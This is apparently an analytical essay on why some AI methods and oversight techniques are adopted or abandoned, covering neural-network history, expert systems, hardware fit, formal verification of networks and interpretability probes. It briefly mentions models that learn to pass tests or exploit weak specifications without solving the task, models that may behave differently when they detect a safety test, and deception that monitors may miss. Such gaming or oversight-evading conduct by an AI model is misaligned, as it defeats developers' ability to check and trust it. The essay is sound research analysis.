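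Rosenblatt carried on, but with little support. His main funder, the Office of Naval Research, typically had $40,000 or $50,000 for a project, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA preferred symbolic AI, and by one estimate it supplied about 75% of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the naval office, recalled that well before 1969 Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums because he was not offering a large practical pay-off. Minsky and Papert said they wrote the book partly to stop money and effort going into neural network projects they considered misguided.

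The funders did not divide neatly into two camps. The Office of Naval Research, which funded Rosenblatt, also supported Minsky's early work, according to a history column in *Communications of the ACM*. More money might not have helped Rosenblatt much. Marshall Yovits, who had funded him at the office, thought a bigger machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Denicoff also doubted that large sums would necessarily have made the difference. Both men were defending their own office's decisions, so their doubts deserve some caution.

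Symbolic AI also benefited from its choice of hardware. Neural network groups built special machines with physically adjustable weights, while symbolic AI researchers wrote programs for digital computers, to which a few well-funded centres had privileged access. Digital computers then improved very quickly, and symbolic AI improved with them.

### The missing training method

Rosenblatt's units switched abruptly between off and on. A small change in a weight usually doesn't change such a unit's output, so gradient training has no slope to follow. Backpropagation, the method that eventually solved the problem, uses units whose output varies smoothly. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower that error.

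Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out a version of backpropagation in the early 1970s. He told Olazaran that he explained to Minsky how smooth units would get around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky was not interested. Minsky also remembered the idea, but said he had not considered it practical because it learned slowly and methods of that type tended to get stuck at a solution that no small change could improve. By Werbos's account, his examiners did not think that training a multilayer perceptron was enough for a doctorate, so he applied the method to political forecasting instead.

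It is hard to know what would have happened if somebody had funded Werbos. Papert later said the neural network experiments of 1986 were so small that anyone could have run them in 1970, but Minsky thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. If Papert was right, the hardware was good enough for a convincing demonstration 16 years before one happened, but nobody had both the method and the support to try it.

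Neural networks therefore seem to have lost for both reasons. In the 1960s they did not work well, because nobody could train more than one layer. In the 1970s poor funding and the field's reputation made it less likely that anyone would find or use the solution. The 1970s provide better evidence for the fit hypothesis, but that evidence depends heavily on Werbos's own account.

Olazaran puts much more weight on social causes. His school of sociology holds that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute, so the winning side's technical superiority is a result of the dispute and cannot explain how it ended. Anyone who assumes this will find social causes in every case, including those where the losing method did not work. His interviews are more useful than his theory, and several of the researchers he spoke to gave technical failure as a main reason for leaving.

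### The revival and the new official history

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the experiments that made backpropagation famous. One of their networks learned to determine whether an odd or even number of its four inputs were on, a tiny version of one of the problems in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*. Training took 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 possible patterns, or 45,200 in all. Rumelhart and his colleagues took results like this as an answer to the book. Minsky and Papert replied that they could not tell whether 45,200 was good or bad, and doubted the method would work on larger problems.

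Researchers joined the field anyway. One count put it at about 200 people in 1986 and 1,200 in 1988. Part of the attraction was NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud. After about 12 hours of training it reached 95% accuracy on the words it had practised and 78% on new text from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial product that used hand-written rules, performed better. But NETtalk had taken a summer to develop, while people said that DECtalk had taken 15 years. (Dennis Klatt, whose research was behind DECtalk, objected that the comparable part had taken only three.)

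Researchers here seem to have preferred a method that did worse in a direct comparison. They had a reason other than convenience, because NETtalk had improved so quickly that they expected learned systems to overtake written rules. The comparison also had little commercial effect, since nobody turned NETtalk into a product. DARPA, as ARPA was by then called, was also cautious. It approved $33 million over 28 months, partly to compare neural networks with conventional methods, although an eight-year programme costing $390 million had been under discussion.

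Accounts of the 1960s changed as neural networks lost and regained popularity. In 1981 Minsky said that *Perceptrons* had stopped the flood of papers on perceptrons, and joked that the book was too good because it left nothing for students to do. In 1988, when neural networks were popular again, Papert wrote that the AI community had wrongly taken the book as proof that they were "universally bad", and that more than half of the book reported findings in their favour. Olazaran argued in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) that symbolic AI's rise to dominance produced the story of a decisive proof, and that researchers rewrote that story after neural networks revived.

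His own interviews have the same weakness, because he did his fieldwork in the United States in late 1989, when everyone he met knew that neural networks had come back. Anyone studying why developers dropped an oversight technique would do better to look for budgets, emails and test results from the time of the decision than to ask the developers years later.

After the revival, researchers still could not practically train networks with many layers. Hooker blames a lack of suitable software as well as the unsuitable processors. LISP and Prolog, the languages AI students were expected to know until the mid-1990s, were awkward for neural networks, so most neural network researchers had to write in lower-level languages. Good software for training the networks began to appear only in the 2000s, around the time researchers started using graphics chips.

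### Expert systems

Expert systems, which are programs that apply many "if–then" rules taken from human specialists, had the tools and money that neural networks lacked. The programming languages LISP and Prolog suited such rules well. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year, $850 million computing project that emphasised knowledge-based systems of this kind, and the American and British governments responded with their own programmes.

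One of the best-known expert systems was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital's customers ordered computers as long lists of parts, and if a list had a mistake, the machine could arrive without a cable or with more parts than its cabinet could hold. XCON checked each order, added any missing parts and worked out where everything should go.

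XCON configured computer orders one rule at a time. A simplified rule might read, "If a disk drive has no connection, and there is a connection with room for another drive, and the right cable is known, then attach the drive to that connection." XCON kept a description of the half-finished computer in its memory, looked for rules whose conditions matched, applied one, updated the description and repeated the process until the order was complete. Digital estimated that XCON saved it about $25 million a year in the mid-1980s, and by 1989 it estimated that XCON and its related systems saved more than $40 million a year.

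XCON had about 750 rules when it went into regular use in 1980. By 1987, according to Elliot Soloway, Judith Bachant and Keith Jensen, it had about 6,200, and roughly half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week, as Digital introduced new products. They described the system's performance as satisfactory but said it was getting harder and harder to change.

The difficulty of editing rules grows faster than their number, because a new rule can interfere with any existing one. Going from 750 rules to 6,200, about an eightfold increase, raises the number of possible pairs nearly seventyfold, from about 281,000 to about 19 million. The rules in most pairs never affect each other, but whoever edits a rule has to know which ones do.

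Enthusiasm for expert systems faded from the late 1980s, probably because they were expensive to run and did badly at tasks such as recognising speech or images, where specialists cannot state the rules they use. Poor fit with the tools of the day cannot be the reason, and no learned system beat XCON in a test. Companies still use hand-written rules where people can state the rules and need to know exactly what a program will do, as in tax software or product ordering. For oversight, XCON suggests that a rule-based method can work well and save money for years, and that its upkeep deserves as much attention as its accuracy.

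### Hand-designed image features and ImageNet

Before 2012, most programs for recognising objects in photographs worked in two stages. First, a formula designed by researchers turned the picture into a list of measurements called features. A popular formula, SIFT, takes the area around a distinctive point, divides it into 16 squares, and measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each square, which gives 128 numbers. Then a trained classifier used the features to decide what the picture showed, but its training couldn't change the features.

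The annual ImageNet contest compared such programs on photographs from 1,000 categories, after giving every team the same 1.2 million labelled examples. A program had five guesses for each photograph and was wrong if none matched the label. In 2012 a neural network from Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won with an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which combined several kinds of hand-designed features, was at 26.2%. The 2011 winner's error rate was 25.8%, so the older approach had made no progress in a year.

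The Toronto team used gradient training for every layer of its 2012 ImageNet network, including the layers that replaced hand-designed features such as SIFT. It trained the network on two graphics cards, so its success depended on hardware that had not existed in the 1990s. But anyone could buy those cards in 2012, and most vision researchers had invested their software, skills and reputations in hand-designed features, which made neural networks the inconvenient choice for them. They switched anyway, and within about two years nearly all the leading ImageNet entries were neural networks.

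Of the three histories, this is the clearest case of a method winning because it worked better. It also shows that a good test can help settle a dispute. The new approach won by a large margin on a test that was the same for everyone, and defenders of the old approach had no plausible way to explain the result away.

### Capsule networks and the cost of leaving standard tools

Once neural networks became dominant, other ideas had to compete with them on hardware designed for neural networks. Hooker gives capsule networks, which Hinton and two colleagues published in 2017, as an example of an idea that runs badly on this hardware.

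A unit in an ordinary network outputs one number, which shows how strongly it has detected something, while a capsule outputs several numbers that form a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that an object is present, and its direction represents properties such as the object's position and angle. Since a probability can't be more than 1, a "squashing" step changes a length of L to L² ÷ (1 + L²). For example, a length of 3 becomes 0.9, and a length of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

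In the next step, called "routing by agreement", a capsule that has detected a nose and one that has detected a mouth each predict where the face should be. If their predictions agree, the network strengthens their connections to the face capsule, and it repeats this calculation several times for every image. A long series of small steps like this wastes most of the capacity of chips built for large matrix multiplications.

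The 2017 version was also less accurate than the best conventional networks of the time, with an error rate of about 10.6% against around 3% on a standard collection of small colour photographs. Conventional networks had already been improved for years, and slow experiments made it harder for capsule networks to catch up. Hooker doesn't claim that capsule networks were the better idea.

Poor fit can also be temporary. Hooker describes how researchers learned to shrink neural networks by removing individual weights that contributed little. Existing chips could not take advantage of the gaps. But the technique could make commercial networks cheaper to run, so chip designers began to support it, and the first such chips were on sale by 2020. An oversight technique with an obvious commercial benefit might get similar support.

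In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured what researchers lose when they leave the usual combination of software and chips. They sampled about 63 functions, some common and some rarely used, from each of three popular machine learning frameworks, the software libraries researchers use to write models. They ran the libraries' own tests on graphics chips (GPUs) and on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

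| Framework | Functions that failed partly or completely on GPUs | On TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

PyTorch lost over 40% of its key functions on TPUs, and that one cell of this table is the source of the often-repeated finding that frameworks can lose that much on other hardware. JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, lost almost none. Popular functions did no better than obscure ones, with 46% of the most used PyTorch functions failing on TPUs.

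Of the 43 PyTorch functions that Mince and colleagues could time on both a GPU and a TPU, 81% took more than ten times as long on the TPU. A sorting function took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU. Convolution, the main operation in the network that won ImageNet, slowed only from 46 milliseconds to 67. These short tests probably exaggerate the slowdown, because real training runs are long.

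The figures describe a 2022 version of PyTorch and chips that Nvidia and Google have since replaced. Newer chips alone may not have helped much, since the failure rates on two generations of GPU differed by about one percentage point. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google was working with Meta to make PyTorch run better on TPUs. This suggests that Google was still losing customers because of the problem, but Reuters did not give a new failure rate.

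An oversight technique that needs unusual operations could turn out to be unusable or thousands of times slower on a developer's hardware, and its inventors might not find out until they tried it there. Learned monitors should mostly avoid this problem.

### What case histories leave out

Neural networks are famous as a wrongly abandoned idea because they came back. Other abandoned ideas might have done just as well with a second chance, and researchers were certainly right to drop many others, but few people write histories of either kind. This survivorship bias means that three well-known histories can't show how often a good approach loses because of poor fit.

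Newell (1983), one of the founders of symbolic AI, described histories that trace a success back to its origins, "adding only a few dead-ending branches". Even prominent approaches can be forgotten. According to a history column in *Communications of the ACM*, the philosopher Andy Clark listed three main approaches to AI in a 1996 AI textbook: symbolic AI, neural networks and artificial life, which included programs that reproduce and evolve. Artificial life rarely appears in accounts of why AI methods succeed or fail.

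Garvey (2018) notes in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that AI insiders wrote most histories of the field, usually from an American point of view. This makes the abandonment of neural networks look more complete than it was. Research continued through the 1970s in Finland, Germany, Britain and Japan, often among people more interested in the brain than in building intelligent machines.

All these histories also concern capability, where it is relatively easy to see which method works. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the 2012 winner would make about 153 mistakes and the runner-up about 262. But suppose one oversight technique lets through two serious failures in every 10,000 conversations and another lets through one. If a developer tests each on 1,000 conversations, there is about a 74% chance that neither test will show any failures.

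A larger test would reveal the difference if someone recognises the failures. Some are easy to recognise: if a chatbot insults its users or gives out private addresses, people will complain, and the developer will soon know that its filter is not working. If a safety technique misses a deception, there may be no complaints, so the developer may not find out quickly that the technique has failed.

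Even a good benchmark can show that a method was wrongly abandoned only if somebody tests the method on it. Seventeen years passed between *Perceptrons* and the famous backpropagation results, although anyone could have checked whether a network had learned exclusive or. For hidden failures, researchers can build a benchmark by planting a known flaw in a model and seeing which techniques find it, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

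## Formal verification: benchmark results and the record of a public programme

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated specification for every input in a given range. If the proof is correct and covers the right inputs and the right property, it rules out rare failures that a test can miss, so verification seems well suited to failures that nobody notices. It is among the methods that fit gradient training least, because a proof involves no learning, and it is not part of the standard pipeline for language models. If verification worked well for these models and developers ignored it anyway, that would be strong evidence for the fit hypothesis.

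### What a verifier proves

A specification for a neural network consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for all of them. The most widely studied property is local robustness. Researchers take a photograph that the network classifies correctly, let every pixel change by a small amount, and require the answer to stay the same. A verifier refutes the property by finding a counterexample, which is an allowed input that breaks the condition, or proves it by showing that none exists. It may also run out of time before doing either.

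The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, works out the lowest and highest value each unit can take, one layer at a time. Take a network with two inputs, x1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. Its two hidden units are ReLUs, a common type of unit that passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0:

h1 = ReLU(2x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
output = h1 − h2

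The lowest value of 2x1 − x2 is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the highest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. The sum x1 + x2 ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. All these values are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The method's lower bound on the output is the lowest h1 minus the highest h2, or 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. Its upper bound is the highest h1 minus the lowest h2, or 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6.

The true range has a width of 0.6, not 1. Since both units pass on their input unchanged, the output is (2x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2) = x1 − 2x2, which runs from −0.2 to 0.4. The interval method gave a wider range because it combined values that cannot occur together, such as h1 = 0.5, which requires x1 = 0.4, and h2 = 0.9, which requires x1 = 0.6.

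The bounds are still safe to rely on, because they always contain the true range. If the specification requires the output to stay below 0.7, the method proves that it does. If the limit is 0.5, the property is true but the method cannot prove it. If the limit is 0.3, the property is false, and x1 = 0.6 with x2 = 0.1 is a counterexample.

### Why depth and exactness are expensive

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a simple example of how the bounds loosen from layer to layer. A layer outputs the sum and the difference of its two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, so both outputs lie between −2 and 2. If a second layer does the same, its first output is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, which still lies between −2 and 2. The interval method does not account for both terms depending on x1, so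 it gives −4 to 4, which is twice as wide. Every further pair of layers doubles this factor, so after ten layers the bounds are 32 times too wide.

Their experiments on networks that read handwritten digits gave a similar result. Replacing more precise bounds with interval bounds for some units in the middle of a network moved the final bounds by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by about 790 in a six-layer one.

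Better methods express each unit's bounds as a formula in the original inputs, so they account for x1 appearing twice. In the hand-worked example, this recovers x1 − 2x2 and the exact range. Units that could be either on or off are harder to bound. If x1 could be as low as 0, then 2x1 − x2 would run from −0.3 to 1.1, and the first ReLU's graph would bend within that range. The verifier has to enclose the bend between straight lines, which makes the bounds somewhat loose again.

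An exact verifier removes this slack by splitting the problem into one case where the unit is on and another where it is off. Two undecided units give four cases, 20 give about a million, and 50 give more than a quadrillion. A good verifier uses quick bounds to rule out large groups of cases at once, but this may not always work. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

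*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) compares the computation needed for approximate bounds and exact verification, using an example network with 50 inputs, 200 hidden units and 12,000 weights. Computing approximate bounds in four passes takes about 48,000 multiplications and additions. If all 200 units were undecided, an exact verifier might have to check 2^200 cases, or about 10^60.

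### What verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Each tool ran on a single rented machine, and the winner's had a 24-gigabyte graphics chip.

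| Networks | Number of weights | Time limit per question | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45, all refuted |
| Photographs in 1,000 categories (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

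When researchers first verified the aircraft networks in 2017, some questions took days and some runs never finished. Three tools now resolve every question, taking less than two minutes on each.

The winner's overall share of 94% falls to 91% without the tiny sentence classifiers, which account for almost a third of the questions. Participants also vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track, and the people who propose benchmarks often remove questions that are too easy. The results are good for comparing tools, but they do not estimate how many of the networks in use could be verified.

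The number of weights alone is also a poor predictor of difficulty. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network in the contest, but some of its questions allow only a single pixel to change. No tool proved any property of the much smaller traffic sign networks. The contest also includes two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Their proposers kept them small, with two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, because transformers are hard to verify. The winner settled 189 of the 272 questions about these transformers and a small object detector.

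The sentence classifiers come closest to the oversight of chatbots. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers reworded each sentence in ways that kept its meaning, found the smallest box containing all the resulting points, and checked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. It did not in 662 of the 1,080 cases. Even a successful proof covers only the small classifier, not how the language model produces the 30 numbers, and a new wording might fall outside the box.

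Poor tools are probably becoming less of an obstacle. A two-person team built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it settled 3,108 questions.

### Running verification on training hardware

α,β-CROWN already runs in PyTorch on graphics chips, so verification's slow progress can't be explained by an inability to use the hardware and software of gradient training. It also takes gradient steps to find the straight lines that give the tightest bounds. These steps adjust the verifier's own settings, not the network's weights.

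Vorobyov and Ilyushin borrowed two techniques that developers use to train models too large for one chip. In fully sharded data parallelism, each chip stores part of the weights, and the chips assemble one complete layer at a time as they need it. This took about 100 lines of code, produced exactly the same bounds and cut peak memory use by 34–39% on wide networks. Tensor parallelism divides the calculation between chips. It cut the memory needed on each chip from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but in deeper networks it relied on interval bounds, which lose precision as described above.

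These experiments used only two chips, so they don't show what hundreds could do. They also revealed a limit that more storage for weights won't remove. In exact verification of one small network, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the verifier's slopes for individual units took up 1.5 gigabytes, so dividing up the weights saved nothing. Verification suits the chips well, but the amount of work it involves is the obstacle.

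### Errors in the verifiers

A proof can be wrong if the program that produces it has errors. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a right one, because a false proof is much worse than no answer. In the main track, the winning tool made one error and the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, made 94, including cases where it reported a counterexample without supplying a valid one.

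Most verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In exact arithmetic, the function x ÷ (|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never falls as x rises. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that it can fall in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. At x = 15 the computer gets 0.9375, and at x = 15.000003 it gets 0.9374999. Errors like this can add up across a network and invalidate a proof.

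Verifying the actual code would solve this problem, but current tools cannot do it reliably. Manino and colleagues gave eight general-purpose software verifiers 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools answered correctly in 11% of cases, answered wrongly in 3%, and reached no verdict in the rest. The largest networks in the test had only 170,000 weights.

### Certified training

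Verification can happen during training. In certified training, developers calculate the worst output that the bounds allow and use gradient training to reduce its error.

Suppose the small network above should give a positive output for every input in its range. At the middle of the range, where x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.2, the output is 0.1, so ordinary training at that point would have no error to correct. Certified training instead uses the lower bound, which is −0.4. If the output is h1 − w × h2, with w = 1 at the start, the lower bound is 0.5 − 0.9w, so gradient steps can raise it by reducing w. Once w reaches 0.5, the bound is 0.05, and the network provably gives a positive output throughout the range. But the network now uses h2 less, and it may have needed h2 to tell other inputs apart.

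This loss is clear in larger networks. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers of VNN-COMP, trained six image classifiers with a recent method of this kind. The table gives the results for the narrower network of each pair. Certified accuracy is the share of test photographs that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier could prove that no allowed change alters the answer.

| Photographs | Allowed change to each colour value (out of 255) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
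|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 categories | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

On CIFAR-10, requiring protection against changes of 8 instead of 2 lowers ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. The best conventional networks already classified about 97% of these photographs correctly in 2017. Their designs differed from those of the certified networks, so certified training may not explain the whole gap, but few product teams would accept a loss anywhere near this size for protection against changes that are hard to see.

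Networks can still be hard to verify after certified training. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 verification queries about Kaulen's networks. It failed to finish 14% of the queries for one of the wider networks. Kaulen chose 60 queries for the contest, deliberately including 18 that had timed out, and the winner resolved 38 of the 60.

Certified training is a good test case for the fit hypothesis because it supplies a training signal, as RLHF does. Researchers have been publishing versions of it since at least 2018, but it has not become part of the standard pipeline for language models, so supplying a training signal was evidently not enough. Someone defending the hypothesis could reasonably reply that certified training fits large networks badly, since interval bounds loosen with depth. But then the important obstacle is scale, and the safety tax in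 lost accuracy would remain even if the bounds were perfect. The case is only a partial counterexample, because no method with a poorer fit has replaced certified training.

Speed also matters more during training than during a final check, and the need for it can undermine the guarantee. One training method, from Leino and colleagues, estimates how fast the gap between a network's top answer and the others can shrink as the input changes. If the gap is 3 and an allowed change can reduce it by at most 2, the answer is safe, meaning no allowed change can alter it. The estimate is quick enough to use in every training step, but it can be too low, and the method can then count an answer as safe when it isn't.

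Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that the program accompanying this method also contained serious bugs. They took an ordinary network for reading handwritten digits and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which hardly affects what the network does. The program then certified 98.42% of 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust, but the researchers found allowed changes that fooled the network on 8,682 of those images.

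After training, their own certifier calculates a guaranteed bound, which takes longer, and they proved that its code is correct. Separating the two calculations seems sensible, because a mistake in the rough estimate used for training only makes one step less useful, while the check that provides the guarantee can run more slowly.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Formal verification can target what an AI system produces, as well as the weights of a leading model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has put £59 million into a programme that mainly set out to check such outputs. David Dalrymple ("davidad") designed the programme, and ARIA published his original thesis in early 2024.

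The plan was for people and AI systems to write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity network, and specify what must not happen there. An AI system would then propose a way of running the network and prove that the proposal met the specification within the model. A "gatekeeper" would let through only proposals with valid proofs. Nobody would need to verify an enormous language model, because the proof concerns the proposal and not the system that wrote it. But the guarantee would depend on how well the mathematical model matches the real network.

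The programme had separate tracks for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the machine learning track would give £18 million to one non-profit organisation to develop the AI capabilities the gatekeeper needed. The applications were to include energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Dalrymple also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

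ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the £18 million. In November 2025, shortly before the deadline, it cancelled the track. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, gives his reasons. Each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, showed the same trend. He now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary skills "soon by default", so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable. He told colleagues that ARIA would probably select none of the applicants, and its chief technology officer asked why they shouldn't stop immediately.

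ARIA continued to fund verification, moving the £18 million into the track for mathematical tools. It gave up a specialised machine learning effort because it expected general-purpose training to do the job sooner, in line with Sutton's bitter lesson. This is ARIA's own account, but the transfer of money is consistent with it.

The second programme thesis, published in May 2026, made a larger change. Ammann, the new programme director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It aims to build open tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software along with proofs that it is correct. One early idea was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

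Cybersecurity is a promising place to start using formal verification because people have already verified real systems there. In an earlier DARPA programme, software with verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including attacks on a helicopter with a crew aboard. The main drawback was that the work of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the software, but Ammann expects AI to reduce that work. Under ARIA's current call for proposals, teams build security software in eight-week cycles and a separate team tries to break it.

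Dropping the gatekeeper plan matters more for AI oversight than cancelling the track. Requiring a proof before deployment would have slowed whoever adopted it first, so the requirement needed agreement among companies or governments. Ammann's explanation for dropping the plan is political and has more to do with the safety tax than with whether a proof can serve as a training signal. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to say whether the new plan works.

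### Proof checkers as graders

One part of formal verification is used in training. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and its kernel is a small program that checks every step. Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even. If it writes the numbers as 2m and 2n and shows that their sum is 2(m + n), the kernel accepts the proof, and the model can receive a score of 1. If it only checks that 2 + 4 and 6 + 8 are even, the kernel rejects the attempt, and the score is 0.

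Developers can use this score for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ammann's reading list includes two systems trained this way: AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The checker supplies a training signal but is not itself trained. After training, the same checker can verify the mathematics an AI system writes, so readers need not follow every step of a long proof to know that it is valid. They still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

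The same method can check code. Developers usually grade AI-written programs by running tests, and a model can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder to exploit, because the model must produce a proof that its program is correct in all cases.

But the model can still exploit a bad specification. Suppose the specification for a list-sorting program says only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a model could prove that it does. The specification also has to say that the output contains the same items as the input. Ammann makes a similar point about the whole programme, that once machines write and check the proofs, people's trust depends on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is funding research on ways for people to examine these, for example by showing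 them surprising cases that a specification allows.

The success of proof checkers is some of the best evidence for the fit hypothesis in this field. Checkers that give quick, automatic scores are now used to train leading systems, while verifiers that analyse a finished network are not. But the checkers' adoption also has a commercial explanation, since better mathematics and coding make a model more valuable. Dalrymple says that AI companies are eager for new tasks to train on. Training with a proof checker mainly improves what a model can do, and does not test whether the model is honest or would misuse a password.

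### Scale, specifications and fit

The main obstacle for language models is specifying what to verify. Even a verifier that could handle a network of any size in a minute would need a mathematical definition of the rule it was checking, and a rule such as "never reveal a private person's address" has no agreed definition. A developer could ask for a proof that the model never writes anything matching a text pattern for street addresses, but the model could still reveal addresses that the pattern misses. A simple filter that blocks the pattern would also give the same guarantee without a proof. The same is true if the developer defines a private address as whatever a learned classifier flags, since the developer could run the classifier on each answer and block any it flags.

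A perfect verifier would be more useful for properties that compare a model's answers to different inputs. A developer might want to prove that a model gives the same advice whether or not the prompt contains signs of a safety test. A filter that checks one answer at a time cannot enforce this. The condition is also easier to write down, at least for a fixed list of signs, and the 2026 version of the VNN-COMP format can express such comparisons. The main obstacle to verifying these properties is scale.

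*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that if the specification covers every text up to a certain length, a verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. A verifier that analyses the weights can avoid trying each one, but it needs a compact mathematical description of the allowed inputs. For variations on a photograph, a range around each pixel value is enough, but nobody has an equally good description of all the ways to ask a harmful question.

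The lack of specifications therefore probably explains most of why developers do not verify the behaviour of language models, and scale explains much of the rest. Poor fit with gradient training explains comparatively little, since verifiers already use the same chips and software as training, and certified training supplies a signal that developers could use. Developers also never rejected a verifier that was better than RLHF at making a language model safe, because no verifier could do that job.

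The best argument for giving fit a larger role is that networks are hard to verify partly because researchers chose designs that train well. Gokavarapu and colleagues describe additive models, which apply a separate function to each input and add up the results. A verifier can find the highest output of an additive model with five inputs by maximising five simple functions one at a time. If researchers had put as much work into additive models as into ordinary networks, verification might be routine.

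Additive models are easy to verify but severely limited. The effect of one input can never depend on another, so they cannot compute exclusive or, the problem that defeated the single-layer perceptron. This limitation matters for language, where the meaning of a word often depends on the words around it. There may be designs between these extremes that are both capable and easy to verify, but Gokavarapu and colleagues describe finding broader classes of models with efficient proofs as an open problem.

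## Head-to-head tests of interpretability methods

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, allows a more direct comparison than formal verifiers and RLHF, which developers never had to choose between for the same job. In 2025 researchers tested two interpretability tools on the same tasks and data. The linear probe, a very simple tool, outperformed the sparse autoencoder (SAE), in which the field had invested heavily. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then cut back its work on SAEs, and by January 2026 Google was using probes in Gemini, its main family of language models.

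### Activations and linear probes

A language model represents each token of a text as a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates from layer to layer. In Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model that anyone can download, the list has 3,584 numbers. Activations can contain information that never appears in the model's output, such as whether a request looks harmful.

A linear probe reads one such property. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and averages over the text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the score of a text with n tokens as

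score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

where x₁ is the list for the first token and w is the probe's own list of weights. If each list had only three numbers, a probe with weights (1, 0.5, −2) would give a token with activations (2, −1, 0.5) a score of 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. The probe then adds a constant to the average and converts the result into a probability. With a constant of 0, a score of 0.5 becomes 62%. The developer decides how high the probability must be before the system flags the text.

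Developers train a probe on examples that people have labelled, for instance as harmful or harmless. Gradient steps adjust w and the constant until the probe's outputs match the labels, while the language model's weights stay the same. Running the probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model has to compute its activations anyway.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its developers thought to look for. Researchers built SAEs to list whatever a model represents, without any labels.

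*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) argued that a model's neurons, the individual units inside its layers, are a poor basis for such a list because many of them respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard for people to understand. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons.

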